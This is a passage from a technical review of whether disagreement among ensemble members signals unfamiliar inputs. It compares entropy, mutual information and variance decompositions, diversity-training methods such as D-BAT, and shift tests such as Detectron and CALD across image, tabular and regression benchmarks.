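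Farag and colleagues credit the added diversity for the gains, but they compared accuracy and calibration in this test, not disagreement. Augmentation also tends to make each model more robust, which could produce the same gains without extra disagreement. Elsewhere, they attribute the small effect of ensembling to limited diversity, since the members shared an architecture, a starting point and an augmentation strategy.

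Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring disagreement. Ensembles trained on greenhouse images of sweet peppers had to detect unfamiliar images, which were either tomatoes from a similar greenhouse or drone photographs of cauliflower fields. One score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high whenever the ensemble is unsure. The other was mutual information, which subtracts the members' average entropy from this, leaving only the part due to their disagreement. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

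| Ensemble | Unfamiliar images | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Adapters | Cauliflower fields | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Full copies | Tomatoes | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Full copies | Cauliflower fields | 0.93 | 0.79 |

On the tomatoes, the differences between members were the better signal. On the cauliflower fields, which look much less like the training images, the adapters' differences were little better than chance, even though entropy separated the images almost perfectly. The members were all unsure about the fields, but in the same way. Farag and colleagues attribute this to known weaknesses of mutual information, which can collapse in large models or after training on few images. The adapters' shared frozen base model is another possible cause. Full copies, in which all the weights could change, lost less of the signal, but they too came from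 one pretrained model and one training run.

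## Disagreement against a single network's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

The entropy of the crop adapters' predictions identified the cauliflower fields that their disagreement missed. An operator can compute entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from a single network's class probabilities. An ensemble takes several times as much compute to train and run, so its disagreement is worth using only if it adds information beyond that network's entropy. Agreement-on-the-line does not establish whether it does, because an estimate for a whole dataset can be accurate even when disagreement on any one input means little.

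The usual argument for disagreement is that networks that fit the same examples must give similar outputs near those examples. Nothing constrains their outputs far from the examples, so the networks should disagree there. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) traces this idea to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) and to Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), and then tests it.

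### Two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty

Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a list of class probabilities p as U = 1 − Σ p². It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. An ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities, and its uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

U(averaged prediction) = average U of the members + variance

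The variance is calculated across members for each class's probability, then summed over the classes. If each member puts all its probability on a single class, this sum equals the chance that two random draws from the ensemble give different answers. Variance therefore extends the disagreement rate to members that spread their probability over several classes.

Entropy, −Σ p log p, splits in the same way:

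entropy(averaged prediction) = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Zamyatin and colleagues used for BatchEnsemble. The table shows both splits for two members and two classes, with entropy in bits.

| Member A | Member B | Ensemble U | Average member U | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
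| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these pairs have the same total uncertainty for different reasons. The members at 90/10 and 10/90 confidently disagree, while both members at 50/50 favour neither answer. The members at 60/40 and 40/60 also favour different answers, but only slightly, so their variance is close to zero.

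Member A's probabilities are the same in the top two rows, so we cannot tell from them whether another network would disagree with it. An ensemble could add that information.

### Variance at a fixed level of member uncertainty

If distance from the training data makes members disagree more, variance should be higher on OOD inputs than on ID inputs with the same average member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. They built ensembles of five copies of each architecture that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10, ImageNetV2 and artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which all have the same classes as the training images.

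Variance rose on the OOD images, as earlier work had found. But Abe and colleagues also fitted curves for the average variance at each level of member uncertainty, and the ID and OOD curves almost coincided. The area under the curve differed by about 1% between ID and OOD data in their main examples, a wide network on CINIC-10 and AlexNet (an early convolutional network) on ImageNetV2.

Overall variance can rise while the curve stays the same, because members are uncertain about more of the OOD images. Suppose that, for both ID and OOD images, variance averages 0.01 when member uncertainty is low and 0.10 when it is high. If 10% of ID images and 40% of OOD images are in the high-uncertainty group, average variance is 0.019 on ID images and 0.046 on OOD images.

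The curves don't match perfectly. Variance increased substantially in a few cases, such as a 169-layer network under the heaviest Gaussian noise. Abe and colleagues discount these cases because they did not recur consistently across models and datasets. They also compared the difference between each pair of curves with the differences from 100 random reshufflings of the ID and OOD images. Many of the differences were not significant, but this does not show that the curves are identical.

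The intuition does hold for some models, such as the Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on the distance from its training points. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5 and tested it from −5 to 5. Its variance was much higher outside the training range, even where the estimated noise was the same. The comparison can therefore detect the effect when it exists, at least on a one-dimensional toy problem.

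Zamyatin and colleagues more recently found that disagreement and the members' own uncertainty rose together. For their ensemble of separately trained networks, total entropy was 0.136 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 0.593 on heavily corrupted ones and 0.829 on house numbers. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, made up 27%, 30% and 33% of those totals, so disagreement grew slightly faster than the members' own uncertainty. These are averages over whole datasets and don't show what happened at a fixed level of uncertainty.

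Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members confidently contradict each other about as often on in-distribution inputs as on out-of-distribution inputs with the same average member uncertainty. Once that uncertainty is known, a conflict therefore adds little evidence that the input is unfamiliar, though it still means that at least one member is wrong.

Abe and colleagues hold the average uncertainty of ensemble members fixed, but an operator with only one network cannot compute that average. They also compared an ensemble with their alternative, a single larger network, to see how closely the two match.

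### Ensembles and larger networks

The variance of the members' predictions measures how much an ensemble gains by averaging them. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. An ensemble's Brier score equals its members' average score minus this variance. If the first class is correct, the members at 90/10 and 10/90 score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. Their averaged prediction scores 0.50, which is lower by the variance of 0.32.

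Abe and colleagues compared this gain, image by image, with the gain from replacing a small network with a larger one. Their ensemble of four 18-layer networks and their single wider network had almost the same accuracy, 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 86% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10.1. The two gains had a correlation of 0.81 on the ID images and 0.76 on the OOD images. The gains of two equally good ensembles, or of two equally good single networks, would have matched about as closely. Small networks therefore tend to disagree on the images that a larger network handles better.

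Ensembles were also no more robust than single networks with the same ID performance. Abe and colleagues plotted OOD against ID performance using 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, along with their own. The result held for accuracy, Brier score and the log of the probability given to the correct class, so diversity gave no extra protection against shift. Ensembles that mixed four architectures of similar accuracy followed the same trend.

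The fit was tighter for ImageNetV2 than for CINIC-10. The fitted accuracy coefficients were 0.105 for single networks and 0.101 for ensembles on ImageNetV2, and 0.029 and 0.039 on CINIC-10. Abe and colleagues describe the differences as at most 1%, which is true only in absolute terms. Chance could explain the CINIC-10 gap, because the single-network coefficient had a standard error of 0.006. On one measure of calibration, ensembles did somewhat better than the trend on CIFAR-10.1, but not on the other datasets.

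These results concern the ensemble's combined answer, which matters for a system that votes. A system that uses one channel to check another relies on error coverage, which Abe and colleagues did not measure.

### Mutual information as a detector

The shifted images in those tests still belonged to the training classes. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested images from outside the training classes, where every predicted class is wrong and the aim is to recognise the image as unfamiliar. They trained five 50-layer networks on 200 ImageNet classes, using different seeds. The nine sets of unfamiliar images included other ImageNet classes, plants and animals, textures, tissue samples, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise.

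Each method scores every image and classifies it as unfamiliar if the score passes a threshold. Xia and Bouganis report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, which is the share of one group that is misclassified when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly. This rate is 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for one that does no better than chance.

They also tested the energy score, −log Σ exp(v), where the v are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Energy is high when no class receives a strong output. The table gives averages over the nine sets. The ranking score is the one Farag and colleagues used for the crop adapters, where 0.5 is chance.

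| Score | Networks | False positive rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 62.1% | 0.860 |
| Energy | 1 | 47.7% | 0.886 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 5 | 58.0% | 0.882 |
| Average entropy | 5 | 57.5% | 0.881 |
| Mutual information | 5 | 78.8% | 0.835 |
| Average energy | 5 | 43.4% | 0.902 |

Mutual information, the only score that isolates disagreement, did worst. With five networks, it scored 17 points below a single network's entropy, and 31 points below it on the plant and animal photographs (59.2% against 90.1%). A single network's energy score also beat every ensemble score except average energy.

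Xia and Bouganis explain the failure by splitting the ensemble's entropy into the members' own entropy and the mutual information, which measures their disagreement. Mutual information is high only when members are individually confident and contradict each other. On most unfamiliar images, the members' own entropy is high, so they rarely disagree confidently. Mutual information is therefore often low on the images that the members' own uncertainty identifies best. This probably also contributed to the adapters' failure on the cauliflower fields.

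The number of members also limits mutual information, which cannot exceed log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, for five members, while entropy over 200 classes can reach 7.6 bits. The members' own entropy can therefore easily make up most of the total, and Xia and Bouganis found that it did. They also found that, at a given average entropy, mutual information was about the same on familiar and unfamiliar images, though slightly higher on textures. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' result on a different task.

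Ensembles still improved detection. Averaging the members' entropies cut the false positive rate from 62.1% to 57.5%, and averaging their energies cut it from 47.7% to 43.4%. Xia and Bouganis explain the gain by treating each member as a detector of unfamiliar images. The members misjudge different images, so an average of their scores is more reliable than one score. In their account, diversity helps by cancelling mistakes, not by making disagreement on an image a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

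Newer methods try to get the same benefit from one network. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) proposes a network that combines several expert opinions internally and compares it with an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. In detecting unfamiliar inputs, the single network scored 91.6 on house numbers against the ensemble's 84.8, and 89.3 on CIFAR-100 images against 89.2. The ensemble was slightly better at identifying its own misclassifications, scoring 99.3 against 99.2.

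Comparing ensemble disagreement with a single network's uncertainty requires inputs that no member trained on. In an ordinary five-fold ensemble, each member leaves out a different fifth of the data, so four of the five members trained on any given case. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) avoids this problem by training three tumour-segmentation networks on one fixed split with different seeds. It compares their disagreement with a single network's confidence on the same 271 held-out cases.

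### When the members are confidently wrong

Mutual information was the best score on ImageNet-O, one of the nine sets. Its creators selected images from outside the training classes on which a trained network made confident predictions. A single network's entropy and energy score both did badly there, with false positive rates of 80.2% and 74.5%. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the selection makes each member confident, which allows the members to conflict. They point to a similar result in machine translation, where measures of diversity detected when models confidently copied an unfamiliar input instead of translating it.

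A second channel is most valuable here, because the first channel's own uncertainty gives no warning. But confident networks don't always disagree. The pretrained PACS networks mostly made the same mistakes when they moved from photos to cartoons. ImageNet-O's images were chosen to defeat confidence scores, so an operator can't use it to estimate how often such inputs occur in use.

### Larger models

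Abe et al. and Xia and Bouganis tested image networks that are small by current standards. One proposal is that disagreement disappears in larger models. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) illustrates this idea with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The more trees each forest had, the less the forests disagreed with one another.

Averaging more trees reduces the random variation in a forest's prediction. If the trees vary independently, the variance with 1,000 trees is a hundredth of the variance with ten. Two large forests then give nearly the same prediction everywhere, including where they have little data.

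A large neural network might likewise behave like an average over many smaller ones. Separately trained copies would then agree on unfamiliar inputs no matter how wrong they were, much as disagreement vanished in the two-layer networks with very wide hidden layers. The forests show that this is possible, but they are not evidence that it happens in large neural networks.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, studied larger pretrained image models with different architectures and training. For each image, they used each model to find the 50 most similar pictures in ImageNet's training set. They measured agreement by the overlap between these lists rather than by comparing the models' answers. They then trained a small network to predict this agreement from one model's internal features. Its predictions correlated at 0.71 to 0.75 with the measured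 agreement, depending on which of three models supplied the features.

Part of that correlation arises because the model that supplied the features was also one of the models compared. When CLIP's features were used to predict the agreement among three other models, the correlation fell to 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. A single model's features therefore contain a good deal of the information about where other models will differ, but not all of it. They were also a less reliable substitute for a second model under heavy shift. On images with Gaussian noise, the correlation fell from 0.73 at the mildest level to 0.39 at the strongest.

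Neither measured nor predicted disagreement was a strong guide to error. Across nine datasets, the rank correlation with the Brier score of a classifier built on CLIP averaged 0.18 for measured disagreement and 0.21 for disagreement predicted from CLIP alone. For ranking CLIP's inputs by risk, running the other models therefore gave no advantage over predicting their disagreement.

Some questions put to language models have more than one acceptable answer. Earlier work cited in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that uncertainty estimates from an ensemble and from one model's output probabilities both performed close to chance on such questions. The paper itself examines disagreement between copies of a small language model at different numerical precisions. It uses benchmarks with a single intended answer, because two models can otherwise differ without either being wrong.

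### Sparse regions of tabular data

Some recent evidence is closer to the original intuition. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, looked for changes to a person's record that would reverse a decision under many different models. To find where models agree, they trained seven kinds of classifier, including a nearest-neighbour method, a random forest and two neural networks, and measured the mutual information among them.

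They also estimated how densely the training data cover each region by training a network to distinguish real records from random noise. The classifiers' disagreement, measured by mutual information, rose sharply as density fell on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 records. It followed the same overall trend on HELOC, a credit dataset of 10,459 records, but less smoothly.

These classifiers work in very different ways, so they may behave more differently away from the data than seven copies of one network would. But Tan and colleagues did not compare mutual information with the classifiers' own uncertainty, so the result doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues. Data are often sparse along the border between two classes, where each classifier is likely to be uncertain too. The low-density records also came from the same datasets as the rest, so this was not a test under distribution shift.

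### Networks that predict numbers

Regression networks predict quantities rather than class probabilities, so a single network gives no measure of its uncertainty unless its designer adds an output for it. This makes the case for an ensemble stronger than it is for classifiers. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested three ways of estimating uncertainty for networks that replace slow engineering simulations by predicting the air pressure and friction over a car's surface.

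They trained the networks only on fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail. They then tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a similar rear shape, and 100 estate cars, which have a blunter one. The methods were:

- an ensemble of five networks, with the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty;
- one network with a Gaussian process as its final layer;
- one network run 20 times with random parts switched off each time (dropout).

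Each car's score was the average uncertainty over its whole surface. The table shows how well that score separated unfamiliar cars from fastbacks (0.5 is chance). It also shows how many times larger the uncertainty and error of the pressure predictions were for estates than for fastbacks.

| Method | Notchbacks detected | Estates detected | Growth in uncertainty | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
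| Ensemble | 0.562 | 0.883 | 1.108 | 1.346 |
| Gaussian process | 0.514 | 0.719 | 1.039 | 1.235 |
| Dropout | 0.451 | 0.650 | 1.029 | 1.183 |

The ensemble detected estates best, and its 95% interval of 0.832 to 0.928 does not overlap with those of the other methods. No method reliably recognised notchbacks, but the networks' errors on them were only about 4% to 5% larger. Uncertainty rose less than error for every method. On estates, the ensemble's disagreement rose by 11% while its error rose by 35%.

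The ranking reversed within individual cars. The Gaussian process's total uncertainty at each surface point had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.73 with the size of the error there, compared with 0.55 to 0.56 for the ensemble. Disagreement was therefore better at detecting unfamiliar cars but worse at showing where a car's prediction was wrong.

The raw disagreement was also far too small, so intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained only 68% on fastbacks. Tangsali and colleagues corrected this by multiplying it by 2.6 to 3.4, a factor they fitted on other fastbacks. The corrected intervals contained 95% of the true values on fastbacks, notchbacks and estates, whereas the Gaussian process's coverage fell from 95% on fastbacks to 91% on estates.

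The size of that correction shows how much error the members shared. If five members' errors were independent and averaged zero, the error of their mean would be a little under half the spread between members. The actual error was about three times the spread, so most of it was common to all five networks.

Shared error mattered most for drag, the quantity engineers need from the prediction. The ensemble's drag estimates were off by 5.7% on fastbacks and 9.9% on estates. A single network did about as well on estates, with an error of 9.7%. No method's uncertainty about drag was consistently related to its error. Tangsali and colleagues point out that when all predictions have the same bias, no score that varies from car to car can rank the errors.

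## Networks trained to disagree on shifted data

The five networks that predicted air pressure on cars shared most of their error. A designer can try to reduce such overlap by training one network to disagree with another. Doing this on in-distribution data lowers accuracy, because the rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of the two networks' error rates. Two networks that disagree on 20% of inputs must have an average error of at least 10%.

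The methods in this section mostly avoid that drawback by using two sets of data. A network learns to match the labels on the training data and to contradict another model on unlabelled inputs from elsewhere. Designers use this training either to build a diverse ensemble before deployment or to test a deployed model for harmful shift.

### Fitting the labels while contradicting another model

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT, for diversity-by-disagreement training. They train model 1 in the usual way. Model 2 then learns from the same labelled examples, with an added penalty for agreeing with model 1 on the unlabelled inputs:

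loss of model 2 = Σ classification loss (labelled data) + α · Σ A (unlabelled data)

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty A. With two classes, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that models 1 and 2 give to the same class. Then

A = −log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in brackets is the chance that two answers drawn independently from these probabilities differ. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If p₂ is 0.1 instead, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If p₁ is 0.5, the bracket is 0.5 whatever p₂ is, so the penalty only affects inputs where model 1 favours one answer. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats one model's predicted class as one option and all other classes together as the alternative.

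The method uses a worst-case argument. Suppose some classifier is right on both the training data and the new data. Model 1 disagrees with that classifier on the new data exactly as often as model 1 is wrong there. This classifier is unknown, but it is one of those that fit the training data. The highest rate of disagreement on the new data between model 1 and any classifier that fits the training data is therefore an upper limit on model 1's error there.

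*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) used this reasoning to build an error bound for unlabelled data. The bound fails if no classifier of the chosen type is right on both sets of data, and it can be too low if training stops short of the maximum disagreement.

### Breaking a shortcut

Suppose a digit's colour and shape both predict its label in the training images. Gradient-based training tends to find the simplest cue, so model 1 learns colour. If the unlabelled images combine colours and shapes freely, model 2 has to match the labels where the two cues agree and contradict model 1 where they differ. A model that uses shape does both. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two binary cues, and the proof needs unlabelled data in which the cues give different answers.

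They tested the method on several image tasks. In three of them, the shortcut predicted the answer perfectly in training but was useless in the test. One of these used coloured digits, and the other two joined a digit to a second picture, with only the second picture determining the answer in the test. They also tested on tissue patches from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and everyday objects in a new style (Office-Home). For each task, the data on which they trained the networks to disagree came either from the test distribution or from another source, such as other kinds of clothes or a different hospital.

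The table gives the OOD accuracy of a standard network and of the better network in a D-BAT pair, along with a lower bound on coverage calculated from those accuracies. If the standard network's error rate is e₁ and the D-BAT network's is e₂, both can be wrong on at most a fraction e₂ of the examples, so the D-BAT network exposes at least 1 − e₂/e₁ of the standard network's errors.

| Task | Source of disagreement data | Standard network | D-BAT network | Floor on coverage |
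|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Test distribution | 12.3% | 90.2% | 89% |
| Coloured digits (five classes) | Other digits | 27.1% | 90.1% | 86% |
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | Test distribution | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89% |
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | Other clothes | 52.9% | 89.0% | 77% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | Test distribution | 50.0% | 73.3% | 47% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | Other objects | 50.0% | 58.0% | 16% |
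| Camelyon17 | Test hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 65% |
| Camelyon17 | Another hospital | 80.3% | 88.8% | 43% |
| Office-Home | Test style | 50.4% | 51.1% | 1% |
| Office-Home | Another style | 51.7% | 51.7% | 0% |

The useful difference between the networks mostly carried over to a shift other than the one they trained on, but the lower bound on coverage fell in every case. In the three artificial tasks, the alternative data broke the same shortcut as the test data. The digits 5 to 9, for example, were randomly coloured, so colour still varied separately from shape. These tasks don't test what happens when a deployment breaks a shortcut that the disagreement data left intact. For example, a second X-ray network trained to disagree on images from a hospital where every patient has a chest tube could still rely on the tube.

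Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT and a related method were both highly sensitive to the choice of unlabelled data. Each method worked well within a certain range of unlabelled data and could do much worse outside it. Training more models did not remove the problem.

The unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut, as Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. If the new images differ visibly from the training images, perhaps because they come from another scanner, model 2 can learn to recognise the scanner and reverse model 1's answers on those images. With two classes, coverage would then be 100% because model 2 would contradict every error, but it would also contradict every correct answer. If model 1 erred on 200 of 1,000 inputs, an operator would receive 1,000 disagreements, 800 of them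 false alarms. Coverage is therefore of little use without a count of the correct answers that the second model disputes.

Combining the predictions of a D-BAT pair reintroduces the shortcut. On Camelyon17, the pair's averaged prediction was 91.9% accurate with disagreement data from the test hospital and 85.9% with data from another hospital. The better network alone was more accurate in both cases, but identifying it requires labels. DivDis, the method Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) present in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, first trains models to differ on unlabelled target data, then uses a few labels from those data to choose a model.

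Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five classes as disagreement data, and then tested them on CIFAR-100 images, which were in neither set. Ordinary ensembles predicted a class with probability above 0.9 for many of these images, while the D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. D-BAT was only slightly less accurate on the five training classes (91.2% versus 92%).

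### Disagreement on hard training images

These experiments were small, and a suitable second dataset may not be available at the scale of ImageNet. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, used the training images instead. Their method rewards members for disagreeing on images that are currently hard for the ensemble. It weights the reward for each image by the ensemble's loss on that image, divided by the square of the average loss in the batch. The average loss is high early in training, so disagreement has little weight until the members have learned the task. To save computation, each step applies the reward to one random pair of members.

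The ensemble's five members shared a frozen pretrained network and differed only in its last two layers. They gave an average of 1.36 distinct answers per image on ordinary ImageNet images, 4.68 on photographs of plants and animals from outside the ImageNet classes, and 4.11 on another collection of unfamiliar images. For an ensemble trained with the D-BAT penalty on a separate set of images, the averages were 1.11, 1.19 and 1.91, in the same order. Disagreement learned on hard ID images therefore carried over strongly to unfamiliar ones, but the ensemble that learned it had an ID accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 85.4% for a single network.

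Rubinstein and colleagues scored the members' differences by taking the highest probability any member gave each class and averaging these values over the classes. If every member is certain, this average is proportional to the number of distinct answers. The table shows how well the score separated OOD images from ordinary ones (0.5 is chance), compared with scores based on the highest class probability.

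| Score | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | Plants and animals | Other unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of one network | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Confidence of an ensemble with varied training settings | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Diversity of an ensemble with different seeds | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Diversity of the ensemble trained to disagree | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

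When members differed only in their seeds, diversity did far worse than one network's confidence, in line with Xia and Bouganis's result. Training the members to disagree made diversity the best score in every column, though its lead over the second-best score was only 0.008 on the plants and animals. Rubinstein and colleagues picked the ensembles by their detection performance on these same image sets, which may inflate the scores.

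The two corruption scores come from a differently tuned ensemble. Its members gave five different answers to every image, including ordinary ones, and its accuracy on ordinary images was 1.0%. It can serve as a detector alongside another classifier, but a designer could not use its members as redundant channels.

Disagreement also does not always indicate an error. On a set of drawings and other renditions, the members differed most on ambiguous images, such as a comic-book picture whose official label was "cowboy hat".

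Abe and colleagues found in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) that forcing diversity can harm ensembles of large networks. One possible reason is that large networks already get most of their training images right, so making them differ on those images has to turn correct answers into wrong ones. Weaker networks make more errors, so they have more room to differ without losing accuracy.

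Training members to disagree does not always reduce accuracy. When Rubinstein and colleagues averaged the predictions of five members, their method reached 48.7% on the renditions, compared with 44.7% for a single network. The D-BAT penalty reached 45.2% and DivDis 41.8%, although both had used unlabelled images from the same set as disagreement data, so access to such data did not guarantee a gain.

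### Detectron, a test for harmful shift

An operator can also run this kind of training after deployment. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train new models, called critics here, to match the deployed model on its training data and contradict it on a batch of new inputs. If the critics succeed unusually often, the training data no longer settle what the answers should be. Their test, Detectron, has five steps:

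1. Collect N unlabelled inputs from the deployment and record the deployed model's answers.
2. Train a critic on the original labelled data, with a small added reward for contradicting those answers. Stop early if its accuracy on held-out ID data drops by more than 5%.
3. Set aside the inputs that the critic contradicts and train another critic on the rest, up to five critics in total. The disagreement rate is the share of the N inputs that at least one critic contradicts.
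4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on N held-out ID inputs, 100 times with different samples and seeds, to find how often critics can contradict the model without any shift.
5. Raise an alarm if the rate from step 3 exceeds 95% of the rates from step 4.

The reward for each contradiction is 1/(N + 1). With N = 50 new inputs, the reward for contradicting all of them is 50/51, slightly less than the reward for getting one more training example right, so a critic can't increase its total reward by getting a training example wrong to contradict more new inputs. Step 4 is necessary because a flexible critic can contradict some ID inputs too. Ginsberg and colleagues found that with too much training, critics contradict nearly everything in both sets, and the difference between the two rates disappears.

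A stricter design would train the critics on half of the new inputs and measure disagreement on the other half. Without a shift, a critic's disagreement count has the same distribution on n unseen new inputs as on n unseen ID inputs. The probability of more disagreements on the new inputs is then at most ½(1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10, this bound is 41%, and a higher probability would prove a shift. But splitting a batch of ten leaves only five inputs to measure on, so Ginsberg and colleagues train and measure on the same inputs, for both the new batch and the ID batches.

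Detectron was tested on three datasets: CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17, and records of heart-disease patients from several countries. The table gives the share of 100 shifted batches that each test detected with 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The false-alarm rate is 5%, so a test that ignored the data would score 5%. One version of Detectron uses the disagreement rate, and the other compares the entropy of the averaged predictions. The ordinary ensembles are fixed before the shift.

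| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83% | 97 / 100 / 96% | 24 / 57 / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92% | 97 / 100 / 100% | 45 / 88 / 100% |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74% | 10 / 11 / 13% | 2 / 0 / 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68% | 14 / 26 / 82% | 13 / 32 / 64% |

The gap is widest on Camelyon17. The fixed networks' disagreement raised an alarm in 13% of batches of 50 images from the new hospital, while the critics' disagreement raised one in 97% of batches of ten. The heart-disease comparison is less direct because Detectron used decision trees there and the ordinary ensembles used small neural networks. The ordinary ensemble and some other tests caught up with Detectron there once they had 100 records.

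*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) adopts Detectron because it needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 inputs. Detectron needs far more computation than comparing two existing models. However, Ginsberg and colleagues found that about ten training batches per critic were enough to separate batches of 100 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 images almost perfectly. The test may also miss a harmful shift if the deployed model is of a type too simple for the task, because the critics are of the same type and may be unable to disagree with it.

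### False alarms on harmless shifts

An alarm from Detectron means that a model equally good on the training data could give different answers on the new inputs. This can be true even if the deployed model classifies every new input correctly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that separates two classes perfectly. The inputs then move to a region with no training examples, where the classifier is still right. A critic can change its decision boundary there to contradict the classifier without losing any accuracy on the training data, so Detectron raises a false alarm.

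They compared Detectron with their own method, which trains a second model on labelled data to predict the size of the deployed model's errors and raises an alarm when the share of inputs with high predicted error rises. With 2,000 inputs, Detectron detected 96% of the harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. The error-prediction method detected only 40%, but only 2% of its alarms were false. With 8,593 inputs, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful shifts and 60% of its alarms were false, while the error-prediction method detected 74% and 4% of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms depends on how many of the simulated shifts were harmless, so an operator might see a different share.

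The first 1,300 inputs in each run came from before any shift, yet Detectron raised alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 runs with 100 inputs and in 1,493 with 1,000. A test calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate should have raised about 85 in each case. Harmless shifts can't explain the excess if nothing had shifted. The unshifted inputs may have differed from the data used for calibration, or the test may have been badly calibrated in this setup.

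The error-prediction method's guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of inputs with high predicted error but low actual error does not grow after the shift. An operator can't check this assumption without labels.

False alarms can harm people as well as waste effort. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with other skin tones. They warn that such alarms could keep a model out of a hospital where it would have helped patients, and that the alarms don't remove the need to collect more varied data.

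Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, changed the quantity that triggers the alarm to the loss on labelled ID rows. Their method, CALD, monitors prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained to take a table of labelled examples as a prompt and classify new rows without further training. CALD briefly adjusts only the network's final part so that it stays correct on a small labelled set of ID rows while contradicting its earlier answers on the new batch. It then measures the loss on the labelled rows.

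If the new rows resemble the training data, learning to contradict the earlier answers on them makes it harder to fit the labelled rows, so the loss stays high. If the new rows differ from the training data, the two goals hardly conflict and the loss drops. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low compared with repeated runs on in-distribution data. On 14 datasets, it matched or beat the 15 rival methods on harmful shifts and better balanced detecting those shifts with ignoring harmless ones.

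The theory behind CALD covers only extreme shifts. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the theorem's condition on ten datasets. None met it, although the predicted change in interference appeared on nine of them. A second result limits false alarms on ID data to α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen rate and K the number of calibration runs, which is about 6% for α = 5% and K = 100. This limit does not apply to the main comparison of methods, because the researchers used known OOD data to choose its learning rates.

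### A loss that fails with more than two classes

Gradient descent also can't directly maximise the number of disagreements a critic produces, because a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Marchant and colleagues proved that, with more than two classes, a critic can perfectly minimise the surrogate losses of Ginsberg and colleagues and of Rosenfeld and Garg without reaching the greatest possible disagreement.

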